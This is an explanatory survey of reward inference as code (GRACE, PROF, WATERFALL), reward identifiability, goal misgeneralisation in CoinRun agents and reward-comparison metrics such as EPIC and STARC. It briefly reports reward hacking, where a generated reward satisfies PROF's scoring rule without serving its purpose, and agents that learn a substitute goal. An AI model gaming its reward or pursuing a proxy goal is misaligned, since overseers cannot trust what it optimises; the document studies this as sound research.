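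The third reward describes a simple goal correctly, but the formula scores it worse than the constant reward above it. The third and fourth rewards both have perfect separation accuracy, but they would produce very different behaviour. An episode in the BabyAI mazes ends on success or after 100 steps. Under the fourth reward, an agent that wanders for 100 steps without reaching the goal collects 900, while one that reaches it in ten steps collects 9 × 9 + 10 = 91. Separation accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so it can't determine their sizes.

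It is unclear which score guided the search. The choice of score affects how strongly the search favours good programs, because a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(fitness). If fitness means accuracy, a perfect program is only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as one with an accuracy of 0.5. If fitness means the score given by the formula, the first reward in the table is about 27,000 times as likely to be chosen as the fourth.

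### Results on MuJoCo

MuJoCo is a hard test for reward code because its states are lists of numbers that describe joints and speeds, with no objects or events to name. GRACE added negative trajectories from its own agents ten times per task. The language model wrote debugging functions to find patterns in the numbers by comparing each number's average and spread in the positive and negative states.

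The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five runs. The second column shows agents trained with PPO on the true reward. The numbers in brackets after GAIL and AIRL are how many demonstrations each method received. The results for GAIL with 10 demonstrations come from the January 2026 version of the paper.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL (10) | GAIL (200) | AIRL (200) |
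|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 ± 54 | 2143 ± 80 | 2106 ± 76 | 1902 ± 183 | 2056 ± 92 | 2028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2675 ± 292 | 2072 ± 576 | 2229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1982 ± 101 | 2108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6239 ± 237 | 5707 ± 210 | 6085 ± 804 | 3871 ± 408 | 5521 ± 674 | 4308 ± 306 |
| Humanoid | 6455 ± 302 | 5809 ± 106 | 5921 ± 301 | 4772 ± 251 | 6521 ± 337 | 6512 ± 291 |

GRACE did worse than GAIL and AIRL on Humanoid, although Sapora and colleagues write that it consistently matches or outperforms the baselines. GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations both did as well as agents trained on the true reward, while GRACE fell about 10% short. The researchers suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers written as text.

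On Walker, the differences between GRACE and the two baselines trained on 200 demonstrations are small compared with the variation between runs. GRACE has a slight lead on Hopper, and its clearest win over a 200-demonstration baseline is against AIRL on Ant. GRACE beats GAIL trained on 10 demonstrations on every task, but the paper doesn't report how many demonstrations GRACE received on MuJoCo, so its efficiency there is hard to judge.

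Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4o, so the method does not seem to depend on one company's model.

### Results on BabyAI

BabyAI is a collection of small grid mazes with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, with a scripted bot as the demonstrator. Because an episode ends on success, they counted only the last state of each demonstration as positive. They added no trajectories from trained agents, so the search itself needed no reinforcement learning.

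For each level, the search found a reward that perfectly separated the held-out trajectories. Another search inferred a single reward for all the levels, which takes the instruction as an input, in fewer than 100 generations. During that search, the model wrote many new helper functions in the first ten generations and mostly reused them afterwards. It started making heavy use of one that summarises a set of goals when it reorganised the code at generation 30.

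They then trained new agents on the rewards for 10 million steps. The table gives the final success rates for some of the levels and for the multi-task reward. GRACE had 8 demonstrations per task, and GAIL had 2,000.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| GoToLocalS8N7 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
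| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 levels. With only 8 demonstrations, GAIL's success rate was close to zero on most levels.

Agents trained on GRACE's reward also beat those trained on the true reward on seven levels, tied on nine and did worse on four. The true reward is sparse, while GRACE can add rewards for partial progress that make a task easier to learn, so its large wins, such as on OpenDoorLoc, don't show that its reward describes the task better. On some levels, such as PickupLoc, even agents trained on the true reward rarely succeeded, so a low score there is weak evidence against the inferred reward. Stronger evidence comes from one of the three levels that the researchers invented for the study, where agents succeeded 79% of the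 time with the true reward but only 35% with GRACE's.

### How many demonstrations GRACE needs

Sapora and colleagues repeated the search with fewer trajectories and measured the average separation accuracy across the 20 levels.

| Negative trajectories | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
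| 4 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Additional demonstrations helped far more than additional negative trajectories, possibly because a single demonstration doesn't show which features of its final state matter. If the agent ends up facing a red ball in the top corner, the reward could depend on the ball, its colour or the corner. A demonstration in a second maze with the ball elsewhere rules out the corner. Random trajectories seldom come close enough to the goal to distinguish these possibilities.

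Accuracy with one demonstration is between 0.46 and 0.61. This is close to chance if random guessing would score about 0.5, as it would with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, though the researchers describe the accuracy as non-trivial. It also falls and then rises as negative trajectories are added, which suggests that these averages are noisy.

### The comparison with GAIL

The comparison of 8 demonstrations with 2,000 does not isolate the benefit of writing rewards as code, because the two methods had different inputs on BabyAI. GRACE's programs read a symbolic grid that uses three numbers per cell to give an object's type, its colour, and details such as whether a door is locked. GAIL's reward model was a vision-language model with half a billion parameters, which Sapora and colleagues trained on images of the same mazes. GAIL's model had to learn to recognise the objects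 as well as the goal, while GRACE only had to work out what the numbers meant, and its language model also received an image of the maze to help.

MuJoCo is a more even comparison because its states are already numerical. GRACE's advantage over baselines with 200 demonstrations is much smaller there, and it disappears on Humanoid. Much of GAIL's trouble on BabyAI therefore likely came from the images.

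GRACE also had access to the agent's instructions, which are in effect task descriptions. The printed prompt for finding goal states includes a request to consider "the agent's instruction", and the multi-task reward uses that instruction to determine the goal. The paper nevertheless states that the method needs no description of the task, and that the experiments supplied no description or source code of the environment. Given an instruction to go to the red ball, the model still has to find the ball in the grid and decide what counts as having reached it, but it doesn't have to discover that the demonstrator wanted the ball. MuJoCo has no such instructions, so the results there are better evidence of inference from behaviour alone.

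Two more baselines would help separate these effects. The first is a small neural reward trained on the symbolic grid with the same eight demonstrations and instructions. The second is a language model that writes a reward from the instruction and a description of the grid, without any trajectories. If the second did nearly as well as GRACE, GRACE's reward function would be coming mostly from the instruction and the model's prior knowledge.

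### Android clock tasks

The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on Android phones. There were 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, 8 of pausing a stopwatch and 8 of running one. The search used 80% of these demonstrations. The negative examples were about 800 trajectories from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar. The reward programs read structured text listing the buttons and labels on the screen, while the language model also received images of the screen.

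The inferred rewards again separated the held-out examples perfectly. If the negatives come only from other apps, a program that just checked whether the clock app was open could do the same. Sapora and colleagues allowed the language model to first move unneeded clock-app states into the negative set. This would make the test harder, but the correct answer would then depend on the model's own judgement of which states complete the task.

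The GRACE paper tested its rewards by training a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on the three clock tasks, once with GRACE's rewards and once with the true ones. Average success stayed between about 68% and 72% in both cases throughout training. The agent could evidently succeed on most attempts before training began, so the experiment had little chance of exposing a bad reward. It does show that a language model can write working reward code for a real interface, and that training on this code didn't ruin the agent's performance.

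### Pixels, large datasets and hybrid rewards

Sapora and colleagues name high-dimensional states as GRACE's main limitation. A program can find a ball in a grid by looking for the number that represents it, but "navigate to the cat" is hard to write as a rule about pixels. Programs can also fail abruptly when a hard-coded assumption no longer holds, for example when a colour code changes, whereas neural networks often degrade more gradually.

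It is also unclear whether GRACE would benefit from a very large set of demonstrations. GRACE shows the language model only a sample of mistakes at a time, so a pattern spread thinly across a million demonstrations might never appear in one prompt. With a neural reward, by contrast, training can keep adjusting the weights as more demonstrations arrive.

The researchers propose two ways to combine code with neural networks but don't test either. A reward program could call an existing object detector to find the cat and then apply readable rules to its position. Alternatively, the program could leave a hole for a small neural network trained on the demonstrations. This would extend Zhou and Li's sketches, with the language model writing the structure and a network filling a hole that previously held a number.

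### PROF and other related work

As of December 2026, no independent replication of GRACE was known, nor was any later method that infers reward code from trajectories alone. The closest method is *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a task description as well as a single expert trajectory. PROF is for offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out.

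A language model receives the task's objective and a full definition of its states and actions, and writes five reward functions. PROF ranks them on two principles: the expert's return should be at least as high as that of any other recording, and higher than that of a copy of the expert's trajectory with random noise added. The *dominance score* is

S = ½ · (share of other recordings with returns no higher than λ + share of noisy copies with returns below λ)

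where λ is the expert's return with a 1% tolerance added. If the expert's return is 100, λ is 101. If 90% of the other recordings and 70% of the noisy copies meet the condition, S is 0.8. The model then compares the rewards with the highest and lowest scores, explains in words why one is better, and writes five revised versions of the better one.

The ranking needs no reinforcement learning, but its tolerance can give an uninformative reward a perfect score. A reward of 1 for every step gives a 1,000-step expert a return of 1,000, which makes the threshold λ 1,010. Every noisy copy and every other 1,000-step recording also has a return of 1,000, below the threshold. If no recording is longer than the expert's, this reward gets the maximum score of 1. The language model is unlikely to propose it after reading a description of the task, so the description helps exclude a reward that the trajectory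 alone doesn't rule out.

Sun and colleagues tested PROF on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline learning. They used the highest-return trajectory in each dataset as the expert demonstration, so choosing it required the true reward. They compared PROF with SEABO, which rewards each step according to its distance from the nearest expert step. They used the same algorithm, IQL, to train agents on each method's rewards and on the true reward. The table gives total scores.

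| Datasets | True reward | SEABO | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for MuJoCo | 692.4 | 713.3 | 724.8 |
| Six for AntMaze, a navigation task | 378.0 | 400.8 | 409.4 |

PROF scored 10.8 points higher than SEABO on one Hopper dataset and 15.0 points lower on another. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed PROF's total score on the three HalfCheetah datasets by less than two points, and PROF scored slightly higher than SEABO with all three models.

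Performance peaked after one round of revision on MuJoCo and two on AntMaze, then declined. PROF keeps every reward it generates and returns the one with the highest dominance score, so extra rounds can never lower that score. The decline therefore means that the score had stopped tracking reward quality. Sun and colleagues attribute this to limited information and the risk of reward hacking, in which a program satisfies the scoring rule without serving its purpose.

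Other systems use trajectories in more limited ways. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, Zeng and colleagues generated reward functions from video demonstrations in 2024, but Sun and colleagues describe that system, Video2Reward, as using video to refine rewards. The survey also covers CARD, which improves reward code using trajectory feedback, without a new training run for every revision.

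Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) designed *WATERFALL* to work without demonstrations, unlike GRACE. They argue that demonstrations give a reward designer information that an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment would not have. A model writes ten initial rewards, each from the viewpoint of a different persona, and PPO trains agents on them. A vision-language model then watches pairs of agents, without seeing their scores, and picks winners in a tournament of up to five rounds. The better rewards guide revisions of the others.

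WATERFALL discovers rewards instead of inferring them. Triantafyllidis and colleagues report that it beat Eureka, Code as Reward and other systems, most clearly when the agent could see only part of its environment, but they did not include GRACE among their baselines. In their experiments without a stated goal, the judge must infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, which is close to the IRL problem. They acknowledge that these inferences rely on the model's prior knowledge, and that the same behaviour can fit several objectives.

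## Whether a program that fits is the reward the agent pursued

A reward program can fit every recording perfectly and still be wrong, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Some differences between rewards never affect what an agent does, but others matter once the agent meets a situation that the recordings did not include.

### Differences that no recording can settle

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a *shaping term* to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged:

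R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the terms are added up over a run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving only terms for the first and last states. The agent can't choose its first state, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require Φ to be 0 in any state that ends the run. All runs from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount.

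Suppose Φ is 2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Shaping then adds 2 to the five-line reward for the key-and-door grid when the agent picks up the key and subtracts 2 when it drops the key. It also subtracts 2 when the agent reaches the goal with the key, because the run ends there. A clean run of 12 steps still totals 11. The original and shaped programs have the same best policy, but someone reading the shaped one might conclude that the demonstrator likes holding keys.

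A bonus for progress is not always a shaping term. One of the BabyAI rewards that Sapora and colleagues print returns 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target. The agent collects the 1/(1 + d) bonus at every step, even if it stays still. If it starts ten steps from the target, it earns about 102 by finishing promptly, but about 147 by standing beside the target, facing away, and turning round on the last of the 100 steps. Both runs count as successes, so the success rate is the same. Rewarding only the change in 1/(1 + d), with the correction at the end of the run, would remove the incentive to wait.

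Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited recordings of a demonstrator, and the answer depends on how the demonstrator chooses. Suppose it chooses between two actions according to the usual exponential formula, so that it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. It picks an action that is worse by 1 about 27% of the time, and one that is worse by 10 about once in 22,000 choices. We can therefore infer how much worse an action is from how often the demonstrator picks it. A perfect demonstrator never picks the worse action, so its recordings show which action is better but not by how much.

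A perfect demonstrator also reveals little about places it never visits. If a detour to a side room adds six steps, each penalized by 0.1, the room could contain a prize worth up to 0.6, or any penalty, and the demonstrator would still walk past. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the results for imperfect demonstrators to continuous states and actions. There too, recordings determine the reward only up to shaping and changes to its values in places the demonstrator never goes.

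### A coin at the right-hand wall

Suppose a corridor has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. The demonstrator always starts in cell 5, and a coin always lies in cell 9, against the right-hand wall. Two programs explain why it walks right:

```
def reach_coin(state): return 10 if state.agent == state.coin else 0
def reach_wall(state): return 10 if state.agent == 9 else 0
```

Two reward programs that return the same number at every step recorded in a corridor tie on likelihood, discriminator score and separation accuracy. A thousand more recordings in the same corridor would leave them tied.

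Now someone moves the coin to cell 2, and the demonstrator walks three steps left. This single recording is enough to distinguish the programs. If the only options are going to the coin and going to the wall, the maximum entropy formula gives this trajectory a probability of almost 1 under `reach_coin` and about 1 in 22,000 under `reach_wall`.

A recording with the coin moved can distinguish two rewards only if they predict different behaviour in the new layout. If the coin were in cell 7, it would lie on the way to the wall, and an agent that wanted only the wall would touch it in passing. Moving the coin to cell 2 still does not separate "reach the coin" from "reach something yellow", because both predict the same behaviour there.

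### What the CoinRun agents pursued

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021; conference version 2022) created the same ambiguity in CoinRun, a platform game. They used PPO to train agents to collect a coin worth a reward of 10, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

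The researchers knew the training reward and wanted to know what the agent had learned to pursue, so these were not IRL experiments. But the results show that when the demonstrator in IRL is a trained policy, "the true reward" can mean either the reward it was trained on or the one it learned to pursue. A program that rewarded reaching the coin would match these agents' training reward but mispredict their behavior when the coin moved.

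Checking whether an agent gets a coin is not enough to identify its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran past the coin instead of seeking it out.

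Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall or just to move right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going. Yet the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. An IRL method given only the agent's behaviour would infer the goal "move right", but someone who studied the critic might conclude "reach the wall".

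Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But in a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese in a region of the upper right corner, agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. The amount of variation needed therefore seems to depend on the task.

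Later work treats the problem more generally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment can't distinguish between two goals, the agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and tries to predict their behaviour from how they were trained.

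### Four tests of recovery

The easiest test is to check whether a reward separates the demonstrator's states from other states in held-out recordings. Sapora and colleagues ran this test on BabyAI and Android, and Fu, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test of their regular expressions in new environments. A reward that passes does more than fit the training examples. But if the coin is also at the wall in the held-out recordings, `reach_coin` and `reach_wall` both pass.

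A more demanding test trains an agent on the inferred reward and measures its return under the true one. Sapora and colleagues, Zhou and Li, and Sun and colleagues all relied on versions of it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain that a correct reward can fail this test because the training algorithm doesn't optimise it well, and that a wrong reward can pass if its mistakes don't affect what the agent does in the test environment. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still chooses A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the worst outcome.

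Transfer tests check for such mistakes by changing the environment. Zhou and Li trained new agents in larger grids, which tests whether the reward still works with more rooms, but not whether it depends on the wrong one of two objects that always appear together. Sapora and colleagues inferred rewards for Android tasks from a dataset of recordings and used those rewards in a simulator, but the tasks stayed much the same.

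Even small changes to the dynamics can matter. Suppose an action leads to grass or water with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as 5 for grass and −5 for water, so the demonstrator behaves the same under either. If the action later always leads to water, the two rewards for it differ by 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward can depend on the next state, recordings from one environment may provide almost no information about the reward for transitions whose probabilities change. A grammar that only allows rewards based on the current state and action removes this particular ambiguity, but it also excludes some true rewards.

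According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that recordings of an agent in several environments can guarantee that the inferred reward transfers to new ones if the environments' dynamics differ enough, even when the recordings don't completely identify the reward.

The remaining test compares the inferred reward directly with a known one. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance for this, called EPIC. It first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes shaping, then calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions:

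distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposites. If a reward depends only on the cell the agent enters, the standard form just subtracts a constant, so the distance between `reach_coin` and `reach_wall` is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent is equally likely to enter any of the ten cells:

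| Coin's position in the test | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the wall | 1 | 0 |
| At the wall half the time, otherwise random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always random | 0 | 0.71 |

So even a direct comparison can miss the difference if the test transitions all come from the original corridor.

Gleave and colleagues showed the same weakness with a reward they designed to make the distance misleading. In PointMaze, where an agent must go around a wall to a goal, their *Mirage* reward matches the true one except near a remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares it with four learned rewards. Two of these were learned from data more informative than demonstrations, one from labelled rewards and the other from comparisons between trajectories. The last two columns give the true returns of new agents trained on each reward, in the original maze and in one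 with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random transitions | Distance, random and expert transitions | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| From reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| From comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
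| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards on random transitions, which seldom reach the remote spot. Adding transitions from an expert, who gets around the wall, reveals its flaw.

The policies that AIRL trained together with its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed. A good policy produced during inference is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. This makes Zhou and Li's results more convincing in the larger grids, where they come from new agents, than in the small grids, where the agent learned while the hole values were still changing.

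Researchers have since refined these distances. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC queries learned rewards outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) introduces distances that give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward, whereas EPIC gives only an upper bound. STARC distances must be read differently from EPIC distances. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a STARC distance near 0.5 means two rewards are roughly unrelated, and that almost all pairs of rewards are about this far apart.

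Neither Sapora and colleagues nor Zhou and Li measured such a distance, although the true rewards were available. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues came closer by comparing inferred temporal formulas with the intended ones, as did Shah and colleagues. For BabyAI, a researcher could edit thousands of grids, moving a ball or recolouring a door, and compute both rewards on each. If a GRACE program stores information between steps, the comparison would also have to treat its memory as part of the state.

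When the reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting those that several methods agree on. Agreement is weaker evidence when one language model wrote all the candidates, because they may rest on the same assumptions.

### GRACE's misread tasks

Sapora and colleagues describe two tasks for which GRACE sometimes inferred the wrong reward. In OpenTwoDoors, it often produced a reward for opening both doors in any order. In SortColors, a new level, the agent must carry a red ball and a blue ball into each other's rooms. GRACE sometimes produced a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where the agent dropped them.

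The choice of examples explains why this could happen. On BabyAI, only the last state of each demonstration counts as a positive example. In OpenTwoDoors, both doors are open in that state, and the grid doesn't record which opened first. The negative trajectories come from an untrained agent, which would seldom open both doors in either order. A reward that ignores the order can therefore separate the positive and negative examples perfectly.

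The researchers say that adding a relevant negative trajectory or treating all states from a trained agent as negative easily fixes such errors, but they give no figures for either fix. A recording of someone opening the doors in the wrong order would clearly help, but a person has to know or suspect that the order matters to supply one.

A trained agent could supply negative examples even if nobody knows in advance that the order of the doors matters. Suppose an agent trained on a reward that ignores order opens the doors in the correct order in five of ten runs. If all ten runs are labelled negative, the order-blind reward misclassifies all ten, while a reward that checks order misclassifies five. The search would favour the order-aware reward. But the five correct runs are still mislabelled, so a reward based on some accidental difference between the positive and negative examples could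 score higher.

For OpenTwoDoors, the final success rate of 1.00 is good evidence that an agent can learn the right order from the inferred reward. There is no such evidence for SortColors, because no agent succeeded, even with the true reward. The reported separation accuracy of 1.0 doesn't show whether the final program checks where the balls landed.

### New levels and contamination

BabyAI's code is public, so a language model may have seen its goals and success checks during training. It could then write a reward from memory instead of inferring it. Sapora and colleagues therefore invented three levels:

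| Level | Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortColors | Swap two balls between rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PlaceBetween | Put an object on the line between two others | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | Open the door with the same colour as the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The numbers are final success rates. Only the OpenMatchingDoor results can help distinguish a good reward from a bad one, because agents rarely or never succeeded on the other two tasks even with the true reward. Sapora and colleagues do not explain why GRACE's reward did so much worse on OpenMatchingDoor despite its perfect separation accuracy. The reward might have described the task correctly but been hard to learn from, or it might have been wrong. For example, a program that rewarded opening any door would produce success about a third of the time in a room with three doors. Testing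 the program on edited grids, with the agent at a matching door and then at a non-matching one, could distinguish these explanations.

The new levels also only partly reduce contamination, because they have new goals but reuse BabyAI's objects and the numbers that represent them. A model that has memorised which number means "key" would still have an advantage. Randomly renumbering the objects and colours would be a stronger test, since the model would have to learn what each number means from the recordings. GRACE also had access to each level's instruction, and an instruction such as "open the door matching the key" already describes most of the reward.

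### When a preference for short programs helps

If several programs fit equally well, one option is to prefer the shortest. Ng and Russell called a reward function "a much more parsimonious description of behavior", but they were comparing rewards with policies, so it doesn't follow that the shorter of two reward functions is more likely to be the one the agent pursued.

Preferring shorter programs has good reasons behind it, though. It discourages programs that merely list the recordings, as it did in RERL. Shaping terms also usually add length, so a search that penalises length would choose the plain key-and-door reward over the version with bonuses for holding the key.

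The preference for shorter programs favours the wrong reward when the correct one takes longer to write. Suppose a grammar has a symbol for the wall but none for the coin, so "touch the wall" takes two symbols and "touch something yellow and round" takes four. If each additional symbol halves a program's prior probability, the wall starts out favoured by 4 to 1. Recordings with the coin at the wall don't change those odds, so the length penalty decides the result if there are no other recordings. The recording with the coin in cell 2 favours the coin by about 22,000 to 1, which outweighs the penalty and makes the final odds about 5,500 to 1 for the coin.

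A search for short programs is especially likely to omit rules for rare situations. If lava lies far from every sensible route, a penalty for entering it lengthens the program without improving the fit, so the search will leave it out. An agent trained on the resulting reward could then walk into lava if a shortcut crossed it.

Whether short programs are more accurate also depends on the demonstrator. Langosco and colleagues expect trained agents to adopt substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or yield reward more often. The CoinRun agents did learn "move right", which is simpler to describe than "find the coin". A preference for short programs would probably help with these agents, but it could give the wrong answer for a person who wants the coin.

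However, a goal that is simple for a network may not be short when written in a grammar. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It pursued the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to pass through the red line first. "Reach something yellow" and "reach a line" are equally long, so program length could not have predicted the agent's preference.

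No published experiment seems to have varied only the length penalty and measured how often the method recovered the true reward. GRACE has no such penalty and relies instead on the language model's biases toward certain programs, which come from code people write for human goals. Skalse and colleagues note that when a new environment contains very different states from the old one, the learned reward there depends mostly on such built-in biases.

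### Trained networks as demonstrators

No published study seems to have inferred a reward program from a trained network to find out what the network pursues. GRACE's demonstrations came from a scripted bot in the BabyAI experiments and from people in the Android experiments. The paper does not describe its MuJoCo demonstrator, which may well have been a trained network, but those experiments measured how well new agents walked, not what the demonstrator had learned to pursue.

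The closest work infers rewards represented as neural networks. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2022) applied AIRL to a network that summarises news articles and found that the inferred reward depended more on how often a word appeared than on its length or part of speech. But a new summariser trained with this reward scored only 14.2 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 42.8 for the original. Either the inferred reward was poor or the new network had not learned to maximise it, so the word patterns are uncertain evidence about the original network's goal.

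*IR$^3$* (2026) has a better check, because it compares the reward it reconstructs from a fine-tuned language model directly with the reward the researchers chose for the fine-tuning. It does this for five reward models, though the reconstruction is itself a model with learned parameters.

A trained network may also pursue no stable goal, yet an IRL method will still return the reward that best fits its behavior. Langosco and colleagues tried to detect this in a small grid world by comparing how probable a trajectory was for an agent seeking some square and for a fixed policy without a goal. They calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong square was seeking a goal, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. They caution that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

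The CoinRun agents would make a good first test for reward programs, because researchers already know the training reward and how the agents behave when the coin moves. If the recordings only show the coin at the wall, a language model would probably write "reach the coin", since that is what a person would want. It would need recordings of the agent running past a coin to infer "move right".

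## What a person can learn by reading a reward program

Someone who infers a reward program for the CoinRun agents can tell "move right" from "reach the coin" only if they can read the program. Readability is one of the main reasons researchers give for writing rewards as code. Sapora and colleagues call GRACE's rewards transparent and verifiable, though they report no test with readers. The claim covers four different benefits. A reader might be able to:

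- predict the number that the program gives in a particular situation;
- find an error;
- edit the program so that it rewards something else;
- prove a property that holds in every situation.

Predicting what an agent trained on the reward will do is harder. If the key-and-door program gave a reward of 2 for picking up the key, a reader could state the reward for every event and still not notice that an agent would pick up and drop the key forever.

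### A short program for PixelCopter

In PixelCopter, the player steers between a floor, a ceiling and a series of blocks. *LISR*'s reward for this game, which *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* prints in full, uses 22 operations. The neural reward module in the Curiosity baseline has 5,634 parameters. The inputs are eight numbers, `s_0` to `s_7`. The first seven describe the agent's motion and surroundings, and `s_7` is its action. The program's last calculation is:

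```
reward = add(0, pass_smaller(div_by_10(s_7), z))
```

Here `z` is the result of testing whether two other quantities, `x_1` and `x_2`, are equal. Nine earlier lines compute those two with cosines, a tangent, products and maxima. Sheikh and colleagues decline to call the result interpretable, but write that it "appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables". Working through the printed code leads to a different conclusion:

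1. `x_1` is minus an absolute value, so it is never above 0.
2. `x_2` is either a number that is always at least 0.1 or the square of the action, so it is never below 0.
3. `z` is 1 if `x_1` and `x_2` are equal and 0 otherwise. They can be equal only if both are 0, which requires `s_7` to be 0.
4. The last line returns the smaller of `s_7`/10 and `z`. If `s_7` is 0, the result is 0 whatever `z` is. If `s_7` is anything else, `z` is 0.

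The program is therefore equivalent to min(`s_7`/10, 0), so the positions have no effect. If the game numbers its actions 0 and 1, the reward is 0 at every step. Even with other numbers, the reward gives an agent no reason to avoid the blocks. Either the printed version contains an error or this tree contributed little to the agent's success. A tree that contributed little could still rank well because LISR ranks each tree by the game score of the policy attached to it.

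A reader can predict this reward and prove that it is never positive, but only after simplifying the program by hand. The researchers suggest that someone could trace an unstable policy to a few of the 22 operations, which is realistic for a program this size. But the program's meaning wasn't obvious even to the researchers, despite the low operation count.

### Numbered features in Hopper

Hopper is a one-legged robot in MuJoCo that has to hop forwards. Sapora and colleagues gave the language model no description of the environment, so GRACE's reward refers to state features by number. Three of its lines, with one of the comments, are:

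```
reward += jnp.minimum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0  # Bonus for negative feature 0
reward -= jnp.maximum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0
reward -= jnp.maximum(0.0, -state[0]) * 0.5
```

The comment is wrong. When feature 0 is −1, the first line applies a penalty of 2 and the third subtracts another 0.5. The total is −2.5, compared with −2 when feature 0 is +1. The program makes the same mistake for feature 1. The search could not catch this because fitness depends only on the numbers a program returns. The language model's comments describe what the code is meant to do, and nothing checks them against what it does.

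Changing the code to match the comment might damage a reward that works, since agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With the sign reversed, a value of −1 would earn 1.5, and a person could tell only from the recordings whether that was an improvement.

It is easy to prove that the reward can be positive only when feature 5 is, because every term except the one for positive values of feature 5 is zero or negative. If the experiment kept MuJoCo's usual ordering, `state[5]` is the robot's forward speed, so an agent can earn a positive reward only while moving forwards. The proof is valid without the list of features, but a reader needs the list to infer a goal from it.

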